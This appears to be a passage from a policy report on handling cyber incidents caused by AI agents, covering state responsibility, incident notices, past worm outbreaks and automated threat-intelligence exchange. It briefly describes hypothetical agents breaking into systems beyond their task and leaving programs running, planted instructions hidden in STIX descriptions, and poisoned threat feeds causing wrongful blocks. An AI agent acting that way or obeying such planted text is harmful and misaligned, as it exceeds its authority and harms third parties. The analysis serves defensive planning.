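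Government contracts make this harder. Suppose the neighbour's navy hires a company to map foreign shipping with an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the port to get better data. The commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Lawyers could argue either side, particularly if the contract let the agent choose its methods.

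A state can also become responsible afterwards, by adopting what someone else did. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found that Iran's government had become responsible for the occupation by endorsing and continuing it. A government that learned of a company's accidental break-in and told the company to stay inside the system would face similar responsibility. Passing on a notice about the incident would not have that effect, and officials who fear that it would can state in the notice that the government is not adopting the company's actions.

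Calling the incident an accident does not automatically excuse the state. Under the articles, whether intent matters depends on the rule in question. The articles excuse a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible, unless the state assumed the risk. After the disclosures of 2026, an intelligence service could hardly argue that it was unforeseen for an agent with few safeguards to enter systems nobody had directed it to.

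If the port cannot attribute the conduct to the neighbour, it can still argue that the neighbour should have stopped it. This argument rests on the duty of due diligence, whose best-known statement comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has an obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

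Governments disagree about whether this duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group wrote a similar rule in 2015, but as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat due diligence as a legal duty, as do the European experts who worked with Chen and Coco. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that state practice has not yet established such a duty. Most of the developers in the 2026 cases are American, so the duty would fall most often on the United States, which doubts that it exists.

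Even the duty's supporters say that it depends on knowledge and requires reasonable efforts, not success. A government that has heard nothing from a company may not have breached the duty, which gives it a reason not to ask. Once a notice from the port gives the neighbour the server's address and the time of the attack, the neighbour can no longer say that it did not know. The harm probably also has to be serious, so the duty would cover wiping a port's systems more clearly than looking at Medicare spending figures.

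Lawyers met the same problem with "patriotic hackers", volunteers who attack their country's opponents. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic knocked out Estonian government, bank and news websites. Russia denied involvement and refused a request to help investigate. Two years later, an activist from a pro-Kremlin youth group said he and his friends had taken part on their own initiative. President Putin later compared patriotic hackers to artists who wake up and start painting. Estonia had little prospect of proving that the attacks were legally Russia's, because sympathy and tolerance do not amount to control, but Russia's refusal to help investigate was easier to criticise.

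An incident caused by an AI agent should be easier to investigate than one caused by thousands of anonymous student volunteers. The agent has an operator and a written task, and often a developer that keeps records. A government that receives a precise notice can, within hours, order a company to preserve those records. A government that refuses cannot plausibly claim that the people responsible are too hard to find.

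### What a first notice should contain

OpenAI's email had some of the right contents. It identified the affected page, described what the model had done and offered further help. It was late, it went to one inbox, and its statement about credentials did not last. A better notice would tell the recipient which system acted, who operated it, how far it got, whether it has stopped and whom to call. Suppose a shipping company in the neighbouring country discovers that its agent erased the port's files, and tells its government. The neighbour's CERT might write:

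> This is an incident report, not a vulnerability report. Please confirm receipt by 18:00 UTC. An AI agent erased files on at least 40 of your port's computers between 14:05 and 16:30 UTC on Tuesday. We do not know whether it copied data or took passwords, so please treat any passwords on those computers as stolen. The agent was built on a commercial model and ran without human approval of each step. Its operator, a shipping company in our country, says it asked the agent to collect berth schedules. We have not yet checked this claim. As far as we know, no government body here operated the agent. The company switched the agent off at 16:30 UTC and has kept its logs. We are checking for copies of the agent on other machines. You can reach our duty officer at any hour at the number in the UN directory, and the company's engineer can join the call. We will write again by 09:00 UTC tomorrow,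 and will tell you before we or the company publish anything. This notice is not a statement about legal responsibility.

The first line makes clear that something has already happened, so the recipient does not spend two days testing a flaw. The system line should name the model and version if the sender knows them, because the developer needs both to find its records. The operator line keeps the company's claim separate from what the government has checked. Naming the company in a private notice is usually worth the embarrassment, because the port needs the name to compare the account with its own records.

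The scope line is the most likely to change. The sender should say what it does not know and tell the recipient to assume the worse case, because changing passwords unnecessarily takes little effort. OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" of access to credentials, which a busy reader can easily take to mean that nobody had accessed any. Times should be in UTC, because the Medicare access happened on 18 June in one country and 19 June in the other. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, dated it to July.

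Switching off the agent may not stop the incident, because a program that the agent installed at the port may still be running after the company ends the agent's process. The company should therefore state in the status line what it switched off, when, and what it has not checked yet. If the agent is still active, the company should put that at the top of the notice, along with anything the port can do to block it.

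The sender should give a phone number that someone answers at night, and should send the notice to the victim and the national CERT at the same time. If neither has confirmed receipt by the deadline, the sender should call. Nobody read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and a phone call could have cut that delay to minutes.

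## Stopping an outbreak while governments talk

A phone call can get a notice about a stray agent to the port in minutes, but someone still has to stop the software. In the best-known computer outbreaks since 2003, that job fell mostly to network operators, software companies, volunteers and a researcher on his week off, and rarely to government officials. Messages between governments helped less, and usually later.

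### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched the year before. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, and a single 404-byte packet could infect a vulnerable machine. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

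At that rate, the growth formula predicts that 90% of the vulnerable machines would be infected in under three minutes. Slammer took up to ten minutes because its copies competed for bandwidth. Moore and colleagues' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses, about 43% of them in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic crashed network equipment, grounded flights, and disabled cash machines and an emergency call centre's terminals.

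Within an hour, many network operators were blocking all traffic addressed to the database service that Slammer attacked. This relieved the congested networks but prevented almost no infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The operators were lucky that little important traffic used that service. Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had attacked web servers, the same kind of blocking might have done more harm than the worm. They concluded that people could not respond fast enough to such worms and that defences had to be automatic.

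### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread more slowly but lasted much longer. The number of infected computers probing one research network each hour rose overnight from about 3,000 to 115,000. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, reports that at least five million computers were still infected a year later.

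The worm's author could send new instructions to all of these computers. Every day, each computer generated the same list of 250 domain names (website addresses such as example.com) and tried to contact them. The author only had to register one and put instructions there. But researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they could calculate future names and register them first.

In early 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage domain names formed a volunteer group to do this. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. By the time Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, 83 days after the worm appeared, the volunteers had registered every name for the next ten days.

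Some of the names ended in .cn, China's national suffix, so the group needed help from a registry with close ties to the Chinese government. The members expected this to be difficult, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. Some analysts say the authorities even took over names that other people already owned, without checking who the owners were. But China kept the data it collected from infected computers on its own servers, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

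The author adapted quickly. Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without using the domain names. Another version, due to start contacting names on 1 April, generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 national suffixes. The group had less than three weeks to reach the registries. One accused ICANN of threatening it, and some said they needed a court order to block a name that someone had already registered. Most cooperated, and the group blocked all the names on 1 April.

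Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day. If the group had missed one, only about 1% of those computers would have contacted it that day, whereas a name missed from the old list could have reached every infected computer that was online. The longer list therefore made much more work for the defenders but made each name they missed less useful to the author. A week later, the infected computers passed one another an update that installed fake antivirus software, without needing any of the names.

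Members of the group asked the reviewers not to gloss over its failures. In March, human error left two or three names unregistered (the review gives both figures), which let more computers move to the new version. In all, nearly a million computers moved. The group thought its biggest failure was never cleaning up the infected computers. Members also described exhaustion, uncoordinated contact with internet providers and difficulty holding volunteers to account.

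The group got little formal help from the US government. One member described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", and most members who commented said they gave it information but got none back. These criticisms are slightly unfair, because the government funded the research institute whose analysis of the worm the group relied on.

### WannaCry

WannaCry spread on Friday, 12 May 2017, from 07:44 to 15:03 UTC, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped it without realising it. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30pm British time and found reports on a British platform for sharing threat information that hospital computers were failing. He got a copy of WannaCry from another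 researcher, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain name, and registered the name. He routinely registered such names to count infections and help notify victims, and had registered several thousand in the past year.

Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact that name and shut down if it got an answer. Registering the name therefore protected newly infected computers everywhere. Hutchins did not learn this until more than two hours later, after an employee had wrongly told him that registering the name had set off the encryption. He found out by running the software with and without a connection to the name.

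Normal defensive practice could have made things worse, because blocking the domain name as hostile, or disconnecting an infected computer from the internet, would have let the encryption go ahead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure that others did not mistake Hutchins's servers for criminal ones, and the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, helped notify victims outside Britain. These organisations could vouch for a private researcher whom few victims had heard of, though they did not stop the outbreak themselves.

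MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. The protection depended on the domain name the worm checked, so anyone could get around it by releasing a copy that checked a different name or none at all. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that, by 15 May, the company had found a new version and registered the name it checked.

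The official response was slower. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that NHS England, which runs England's health service, declared a major incident at 4pm British time and put its emergency plans into effect at 6:45pm. By Wikipedia's timing, WannaCry stopped at 4:03pm. The watchdog puts the end in the evening, perhaps because that is when researchers understood what had happened.

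WannaCry locked computers at 34 of the trusts that run England's hospitals. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, and some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. Many local organisations then could not email the national bodies that were supposed to advise them, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

For the first time, the European Union's national response teams used their new network to exchange information about an incident. The European Commission said this proved that cooperation mattered, but it credited "an individual researcher" with reducing the damage (Council of the European Union, *Cybersecurity*, 2017).

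### NotPetya

Nobody found an equivalent off switch for NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and sent out the malware through the program's update system. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) dates the infection of new organisations to between 09:12 and 12:31 UTC. At about 12:33, the attackers restored the update server to its original settings, so they appear, from the logs, to have ended this phase themselves.

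NotPetya spread by itself inside each organisation, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa. Maersk staff ran through the headquarters telling colleagues to unplug their machines, but needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network. The attack crippled 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. The malware also hit a chocolate factory in Australia and Russia's biggest oil company, according to Reuters' *Here's Who the Massive Ransomware Attack Hit Hardest* (2017). WIRED cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

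M.E.Doc's maker could have cut the attack short by disconnecting the update server, but it had not noticed the intruders, so each victim had to disconnect its own computers. The founder of a Ukrainian security firm spent the afternoon of the attack telling every executive who phoned to do this, but many had already lost their networks. Cisco's specialists reached Ukraine on the evening of 29 June, more than two days too late to stop the attack.

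ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) that European response teams shared information about NotPetya and ways to limit its effects. It says this helped national teams respond quickly. An alert from CISA (2017), the US cybersecurity agency, identified M.E.Doc as the route of infection. Such warnings could protect organisations that NotPetya had not yet reached. A call to Moscow could at best have persuaded the attackers to restore the update server sooner, but it could not have stopped the copies already spreading inside Maersk.

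### A faulty update and a leaked flaw

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 damaged far more computers than NotPetya did, but its cause became clear the same day. CrowdStrike says it released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. About five and a half hours after the release, its chief executive, George Kurtz, said publicly that this was not a cyberattack. The company could rule out an attack because it knew what it had just changed. Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes, but technicians had to repair by hand many of the computers that had already received it. A government trying to find out what had happened that morning would have learned much more by calling CrowdStrike than by calling a hostile neighbour.

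Defenders had a chance to act before an outbreak in the case of PHP2Shell, two critical flaws that researchers using AI models found in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to TNW's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word had leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. The restrictions may have helped, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. A website can lift such a restriction within minutes if it proves unnecessary.

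### Who stopped what

| Case | Speed | Scale | First effective action | Who took it | Help from other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Most vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines | Blocked its traffic within an hour, too late to prevent infections | Network operators | None known |
| Conficker | Took hold overnight, then grew for months | At least 5 million computers | Registered its domain names after about 12 weeks | Volunteers, registries and ICANN | China's authorities blocked names under .cn |
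| WannaCry | Worldwide within hours | More than 200,000 computers encrypted | Registered one domain name after about 7 hours | One researcher | The FBI helped notify victims, and EU teams shared information |
| NotPetya | One bank's network in 45 seconds | More than 2,000 companies in Ukraine alone | None in time | Victims disconnected what they could | EU teams shared information |
| CrowdStrike | Update live for 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | Withdrew the update | CrowdStrike | None known |
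| PHP2Shell | Leaked before the fixes came out | No known mass attack by 26 October | Limited access and issued fixes | Website owners and PHP's developers | None known |

These cases support the claim that private and technical networks contain outbreaks while diplomats get involved later. The first effective action in each case came from people who directly controlled a network, a domain name or an update, not from a leader or ambassador.

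But these people were less independent of governments than the word "private" implies. Hutchins learned of WannaCry from a platform that the British government ran, and the Conficker volunteers used research that the American government paid for. Some actions also needed a state's permission. A volunteer in Atlanta could calculate which .cn domain names Conficker would use next, but only people in China could block them all.

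Conficker is the most encouraging case for using cyber crisis channels for AI incidents, because Chinese and American organisations worked against the same worm within weeks. Cooperation was unusually easy politically, since nobody had good evidence that either government was behind the worm and blocking meaningless domain names revealed nothing secret, but the organisations still argued over the data.

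The port may get less cooperation if the erasing software is controlled from a server in a rival country. That country's CERT may need approval before it can talk to foreigners, as Chinese officials below the top level do. The technicians may then know exactly which machine to switch off but be unable to do it. In a case like NotPetya, the rival's intelligence service might be running the attack, and the CERT could be under orders to stall.

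The port then has two ways around the CERT. It can contact the company that rents out the server, the registry that manages the domain name or the developer of the AI model, any of which may be in a friendlier country. It can also ask diplomats to get permission for the technical teams to talk. The request could be as simple as "Please authorise your CERT to discuss this server with ours today." A rival can agree to this much more easily than it can explain the attack, and getting that agreement may be the most useful thing diplomats can do to help contain it. If the rival refuses, the port can still block the server's traffic at its own border, but that won't protect the server's victims elsewhere.

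### Whether AI makes the old methods obsolete

Hutchins thinks security companies exaggerate the danger of "machine-speed" AI attacks. Slammer and WannaCry spread automatically without AI, and he points out that language models are slow compared with ordinary code. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues instead that AI agents already rival elite human hackers and operate at machine speed and global scale.

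The disagreement matters more for targeted break-ins than for worms, which were already too fast for people. In a targeted break-in, a person has usually had to find a way from the first computer to the rest of the network. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to do this in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. He doubts that AI is the cause, because the average had been falling since before ChatGPT came out. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his advice but objects that he trusts these times while rejecting CrowdStrike's figure for the growth in AI-enabled attacks, even though both come from the same data.

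He also cites a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended practice network in only three of ten attempts. That model dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the test is a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

Whoever is right about AI, 29 minutes is little time to get from the first alarm to containment. Hutchins notes on MalwareTech that many organisations take days to review an alert and agree on a response. Some alerts, such as one for a program copying stored passwords, are rarely false. He recommends that these automatically disconnect the computer and lock the accounts used on it, because staff can reconnect a computer later but cannot undo the loss of a whole network. Ordinary security software can do this without AI.

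AI could make containment methods other than disconnecting machines less effective. Slammer attacked one service, WannaCry checked one domain name, and Conficker used lists of domain names that researchers could predict. An agent that adapts may have no such weak point. Conficker's author, presumably a person, got around the volunteers' work within days, and an agent might do so within minutes. Disconnecting machines would still work because it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's next move.

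Disconnecting machines can itself disrupt services, as it did at 46 hospital trusts that were not infected. It suits an office laptop much better than a moving crane. The port should decide in advance which machines a technician or a program may disconnect without approval.

### The first hour

The port's technicians and its official can work in parallel, so the technicians can unplug cables before the official finishes a message. The times below are rough targets, counted from the first alarm.

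1. Within five minutes, technicians disconnect the backups from the network, then the machines that are losing files and the links between parts of the network. They switch off any machine that is still erasing itself, even though this destroys evidence in its memory. Cranes and other dangerous equipment stop safely under local control.
2. Within ten minutes, technicians lock the accounts used on the affected machines and pause software updates. NotPetya used stolen passwords to reach computers that had the latest patches, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure arrived through an update.
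3. Within 15 minutes, staff switch to phones and messaging accounts that do not depend on the port's network. They need a printed list of numbers, because the address book may be on a machine they have just disconnected.
4. Within 20 minutes, technicians send a copy of the software and a record of its traffic to the national CERT. The CERT asks teams abroad whether they are seeing the same thing, and asks the port's software suppliers whether they have just released an update. Automated feeds can pass on some of the technical details.
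5. Within 30 minutes, the official sends the neighbour a short report of the damage and the server's address, and asks it to let the two CERTs talk directly. The port's CERT also contacts the company that rents out the server.
6. Within 45 minutes, analysts test what the software does when it can and cannot reach each address it contacts. They keep an address reachable if contact with it stops the erasing, as with WannaCry. They block the others as narrowly as they can.
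7. By the end of the hour, technicians have counted the affected machines at least twice and can tell ministers whether the number is still growing. They leave foreign machines alone. Even if the neighbour has switched off the server, they keep the port's own machines disconnected until they have checked each one.

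## Letting machines exchange the warnings

Software can pass the port's warning to teams abroad in seconds, and governments and companies already use such software to exchange millions of warnings a year. But most do so with partners they trust, whereas a rival might put false entries into the feed.

### From a finding to a block

Suppose the technicians isolate the file that does the erasing and compute its fingerprint. To share the fingerprint automatically, they write it in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for security software. The standards body OASIS gives a worked example in which one company describes a piece of ransomware and another then finds the same file on its own network. A simplified record for the port might look like this:

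| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | Tells the software what kind of record this is |
| id | indicator--4417 (a real one is much longer) | Lets others refer to the record |
| created | 2026-12-01, 14:40 UTC | Dates the first version of the record |
| modified | 2026-12-01, 14:40 UTC | Dates the latest version, here still the first |
| pattern | A file with the fingerprint 46afeb29… | Tells the recipient what to look for |
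| indicator_types | malicious-activity | Separates hostile files from harmless ones |
| valid_from | 2026-12-01, 14:05 UTC | Says when the warning starts to apply |
| marking | TLP:GREEN | Limits who may see the record |

The technicians publish the record through TAXII, a companion standard that sends such data over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol behind ordinary websites. They put it in a "collection" on a server, which the recipients' computers check for new records. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) reserves the terms for a service that would push records to recipients, but leaves its definition to a later version. How quickly a warning arrives therefore depends on how often the recipient checks. A CERT that checks every five minutes learns of the software within five minutes of publication, while one that checks once a day might not learn of it until the outbreak is over.

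The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol. According to *Traffic Light Protocol*, a summary of its rules, recipients may pass GREEN information to others in their community but may not publish it. They may share AMBER information only with their own organisation and clients who need to know, and anyone may see CLEAR information. The software transmits the label, but people have to follow it. A presentation by Brazil's national CERT, CERT.br (2022), listed among the problems still to be solved how to stop people from treating AMBER information as GREEN.

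The recipient then has to decide whether to believe the record. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) describes how the agency's software scores records out of 100. The software runs four checks in order and stops at the first match. A supposedly hostile file or address scores 10 if it is on a list of known harmless ones, 90 if the agency's own sensors have seen it, 70 if an analyst has already verified it and 50 if another source confirms it. Anything else scores 30. A recipient can, for example, set its own software to ignore everything below 70 and send the rest straight to a firewall or antivirus program for blocking.

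If another port finds the same file, its software can publish a "sighting", a short record that points back to the original warning. The first port then knows it is not the only victim, without anyone having to write an email.

The scoring works badly for new attacks. When the port's record is minutes old, probably no sensor, analyst or other source has confirmed it, so it scores 30 and a recipient with a threshold of 70 ignores it. To block a fast attack in time, the recipient would have to act on unconfirmed records, which are also the easiest to fake.

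### What the American programme achieved

The US government has run a free exchange of this kind, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. The figures below come from a 2025 review by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
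| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The watchdog had already reported in 2024 that the volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA had stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation did not know it existed. But the number of participants halved in 2021, while the volume fell by less than a fifth. The steep drop came in 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns.

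The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant. A cybersecurity company that joined in March supplied 89% of the records in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. The watchdog surveyed 135 participants, and only ten replied. All ten found the service useful, but participants who thought it useless had less reason to answer. An earlier report by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had found limited progress in the quality of the information. None of these numbers measures how many attacks the programme stopped.

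The law behind the programme is also at risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust ones, when they share threat data with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. It has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026.

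*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants limits on government contacts with social media companies in return for renewal. The 35 business groups want long-term renewal and argue that defenders need legal certainty because AI can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed".

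The lapses seem to have done less harm than this suggests. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. He also said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding. He would like the law to cover new kinds of information that AI makes important.

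### MISP and the question of rivals

Many European and NATO bodies use MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military in 2011. The Luxembourg response team CIRCL now leads the project. Each organisation can run its own server and choose which others to synchronise with. It decides whether each record stays internal, goes to its community or travels further. Contributors can mark an entry as suitable for automatic detection, and lists of well-known harmless addresses help catch mistakes. Such a network does not depend on one agency's budget, but its results are hard to measure because nobody can see all of it.

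Rivals could use the same software. Each government would keep its own server at home and release records one at a time, so neither would have to let the other into its systems. But the software cannot give either government a reason to believe the other's records. Members of a friendly network can expel a careless contributor and ask its staff what went wrong. CISA's scoring deliberately leaves out the submitter's reputation, which makes sense among partners, but the port would need to consider that a record came from the government it suspects.

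### A thousand wrongful blocks a day

In 2024 the American programme handled about 28,000 records a day. Suppose AI-driven attacks, which constantly change their files and addresses, push an exchange to a million records a day, and 0.1% of them are wrong. If recipients block everything on the list, they make 1,000 wrongful blocks a day. Most might affect addresses that nobody uses, but one could cut off a hospital's booking system or a server that hundreds of companies share.

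Setting an expiry time on each block reduces the damage. If staff need three days to find and undo each mistake, about 3,000 wrongful blocks are in force at any moment. If every block ends after an hour unless something confirms it, there are about 42. But an attacker can wait an hour and try again.

An adversary can also plant errors chosen for the harm they do. Adding 50 false records to a million would raise the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.105%, so nobody watching the overall rate would notice. Better filters would help less against these than against accidental errors. A filter might remove 90% of the 1,000 accidental errors, leaving 100, but an attacker who had studied the filter could get all 50 planted records through. Planted records would then make up a third of the remaining errors, compared with 5% before filtering.

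An attacker can plant a record without access to the exchange. It could program malware to contact the server of an uninvolved hospital, so that automatic analysis lists the server as part of the attack. Or it could take over a computer at the hospital and use it to probe government networks. CISA's software might then find the computer's address in its own sensor data and score it 90. A list of known harmless addresses protects famous websites better than a small-town hospital. A hostile government inside the exchange could submit the hospital's address directly.

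Even a correct record can lead to a harmful block, as anyone who blocked WannaCry's domain name would have discovered.

The port can avoid most of this by using a rival's records to search its own systems but not to block anything automatically. If the software searches the past week's traffic for an address that turns out to be harmless, it wastes some computing time. If it finds a match, analysts learn within minutes where to look and can decide what to do.

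### What a machine may say for a state

STIX makes it fairly easy to separate facts from blame. One class of records covers things like files, addresses and network traffic, and OASIS says these records "do not capture the who, when, or why". Other record types describe threat actors, campaigns and locations, so a machine could send an accusation against a foreign group as easily as a report about a file. Two rival governments could program their servers to accept only an agreed list of record types.

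| Message | Should a machine send it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Record 4417 arrived at 14:41 UTC" | Yes | The software knows this |
| A file's fingerprint, or an address and a time | Yes | The recipient can look for it on its own network |
| "We withdraw record 4417" | Yes | A fast correction limits the harm |
| "Please keep the logs of this server" | Yes, if it goes to a network that both sides have listed | Complying costs little, even if the request is a mistake |
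| "We have found the same file here" | Only under rules that officials have set | It tells a possible attacker where the malware has reached |
| "Your military did this" | No | It needs a political decision |
| "Stop within an hour or we will respond" | No | It could commit leaders who do not know about it |
| "We will not retaliate" | No | Nobody with authority has agreed to it |
| "None of our agencies was involved" | No | The software cannot know this |

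Promises matter legally as well as politically. In 1974 the International Court of Justice decided that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If a machine sent a promise, the other government would have to guess whether anyone with the authority to make it had meant it.

Automatic receipts may be the most useful messages on the list. In a system like China's, even the junior officer on Ruhl's proposed text channel might hesitate to acknowledge a message, but a server will send a receipt without anyone's approval. That receipt should include a notice that no person has read the message yet, and the server should send a second one when somebody opens it. Otherwise an official might take the first receipt as a sign that the other government is working on the problem.

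### The centre that never opened

The nearest precedent between rivals is an agreement between the United States and Russia to share missile warnings. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It resembled a Trident missile at higher altitudes, and according to the Clinton Library, Russian nuclear forces went on high alert before establishing that it was harmless. The United States and Russia later agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data from their early-warning systems. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that they signed the agreement on 4 June 2000, building on a successful joint project for the year 2000.

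The agreement's text, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), reads much like a design for an automated threat feed. Each report would give the launch time to the minute, the place, the general type of missile and its direction, and the expected time and area of impact if known. The format had no field for intent. Neither side had to identify the sensors behind its data, and both were to report in near real time "if possible". The officers on duty would work together to resolve "ambiguous situations".

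The agreement left taxes for later and barred construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for any damage, which they never did. Around 2001 a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, said Russia was insisting that the United States pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work. He thought testing could begin by the end of 2002 if the two sides resolved this quickly, according to Fox News.

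In June 2008 Jamison was in Moscow for another round of talks, recorded in a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The Americans gave examples of what could go wrong, such as a drunken visitor destroying computers or an accident in the car park. The Russians provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other, but wanted Russian law and insurance to cover American contractors. Their lead negotiator said the foreign ministry could not justify corporate immunity to the Russian parliament.

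The legal disagreement was real, but the lack of urgency probably mattered more. Two governments seriously worried about accidental nuclear war would be unlikely to let a car park stop them. Washington and Moscow could already ask each other about a launch through their hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The new centre also had no fixed date to meet, unlike the joint project for the year 2000.

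An automated cyber exchange would avoid much of the trouble, because it needs no shared building or foreign contractors. The governments would still have to decide who pays if the port's record leads the neighbour to cut off a hospital. A workable rule is that whoever blocks an address pays for the damage, while the sender only has to correct its mistakes promptly. The governments should put this rule in the original agreement, given what happened when the centre's negotiators left liability for later.

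A false report would often have been obvious in the missile case, because each country's own satellites and radars could detect many of the same launches. The neighbour cannot see inside the port's computers, so a false record is much harder to catch.

### AI agents at both ends

An AI agent could group related records and put the urgent ones at the top of a duty officer's list. This would help analysts who have too many alerts, but a mistake could make them miss an important one. The agent should therefore be able to move a record up the list but not remove it. The exchange should also drop STIX's free-text description, because a sender could hide an instruction there, such as "treat this as routine", and language models sometimes follow instructions in their input.

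Letting an agent draft messages is riskier. An agent asked to turn a list of addresses into a diplomatic note might add an unestablished explanation, as the chatbot-assisted report about the Chinese ship's cargo did. Requiring a person to approve every draft offers little protection if there are too many to check carefully. An officer who handles 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each. It is safer to have the agent fill in times and addresses on a fixed form and have the officer write anything else.

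Two automated systems can also trigger each other's alarms. Suppose the port's software blocks an address in the neighbouring country by mistake. The neighbour's software detects the failed connections, classifies them as an attack and publishes the port's address. Other networks then block the port, and its software reports more attacks. If each message triggers 1.5 new ones on average, the tenth round contains about 58 messages for every one at the start. At ten seconds a round, that takes less than two minutes. If each message triggers only 0.5 new ones on average, the exchange dies out.

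Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed a textbook on fly biology above $23 million. As their owners had instructed, the first program set its price slightly below the second's, and the second set its price about 27% above the first's.

Email software guards against such loops with a simple rule that an automatic reply should not trigger another. An exchange between governments could use the same rule and also limit how many addresses the software may block in an hour before it has to call a person. An attacker might hit that limit on purpose to stop the blocking, so the limit should apply only to foreign addresses and leave the port free to disconnect its own machines. A system that strikes back at foreign computers without human approval needs separate limits, because these rules would not restrain it.

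### Whether a narrow channel is worth having

Automation mainly saves time and reduces the need for permission. An official who writes to a contact in the UN directory may wait a day to learn whether the message arrived, while a server can confirm that in a second. Technicians can also send a fingerprint without asking a minister what it implies about the other government. Carrying small warnings every day also tests a feed constantly, whereas a hotline may go unused for years.

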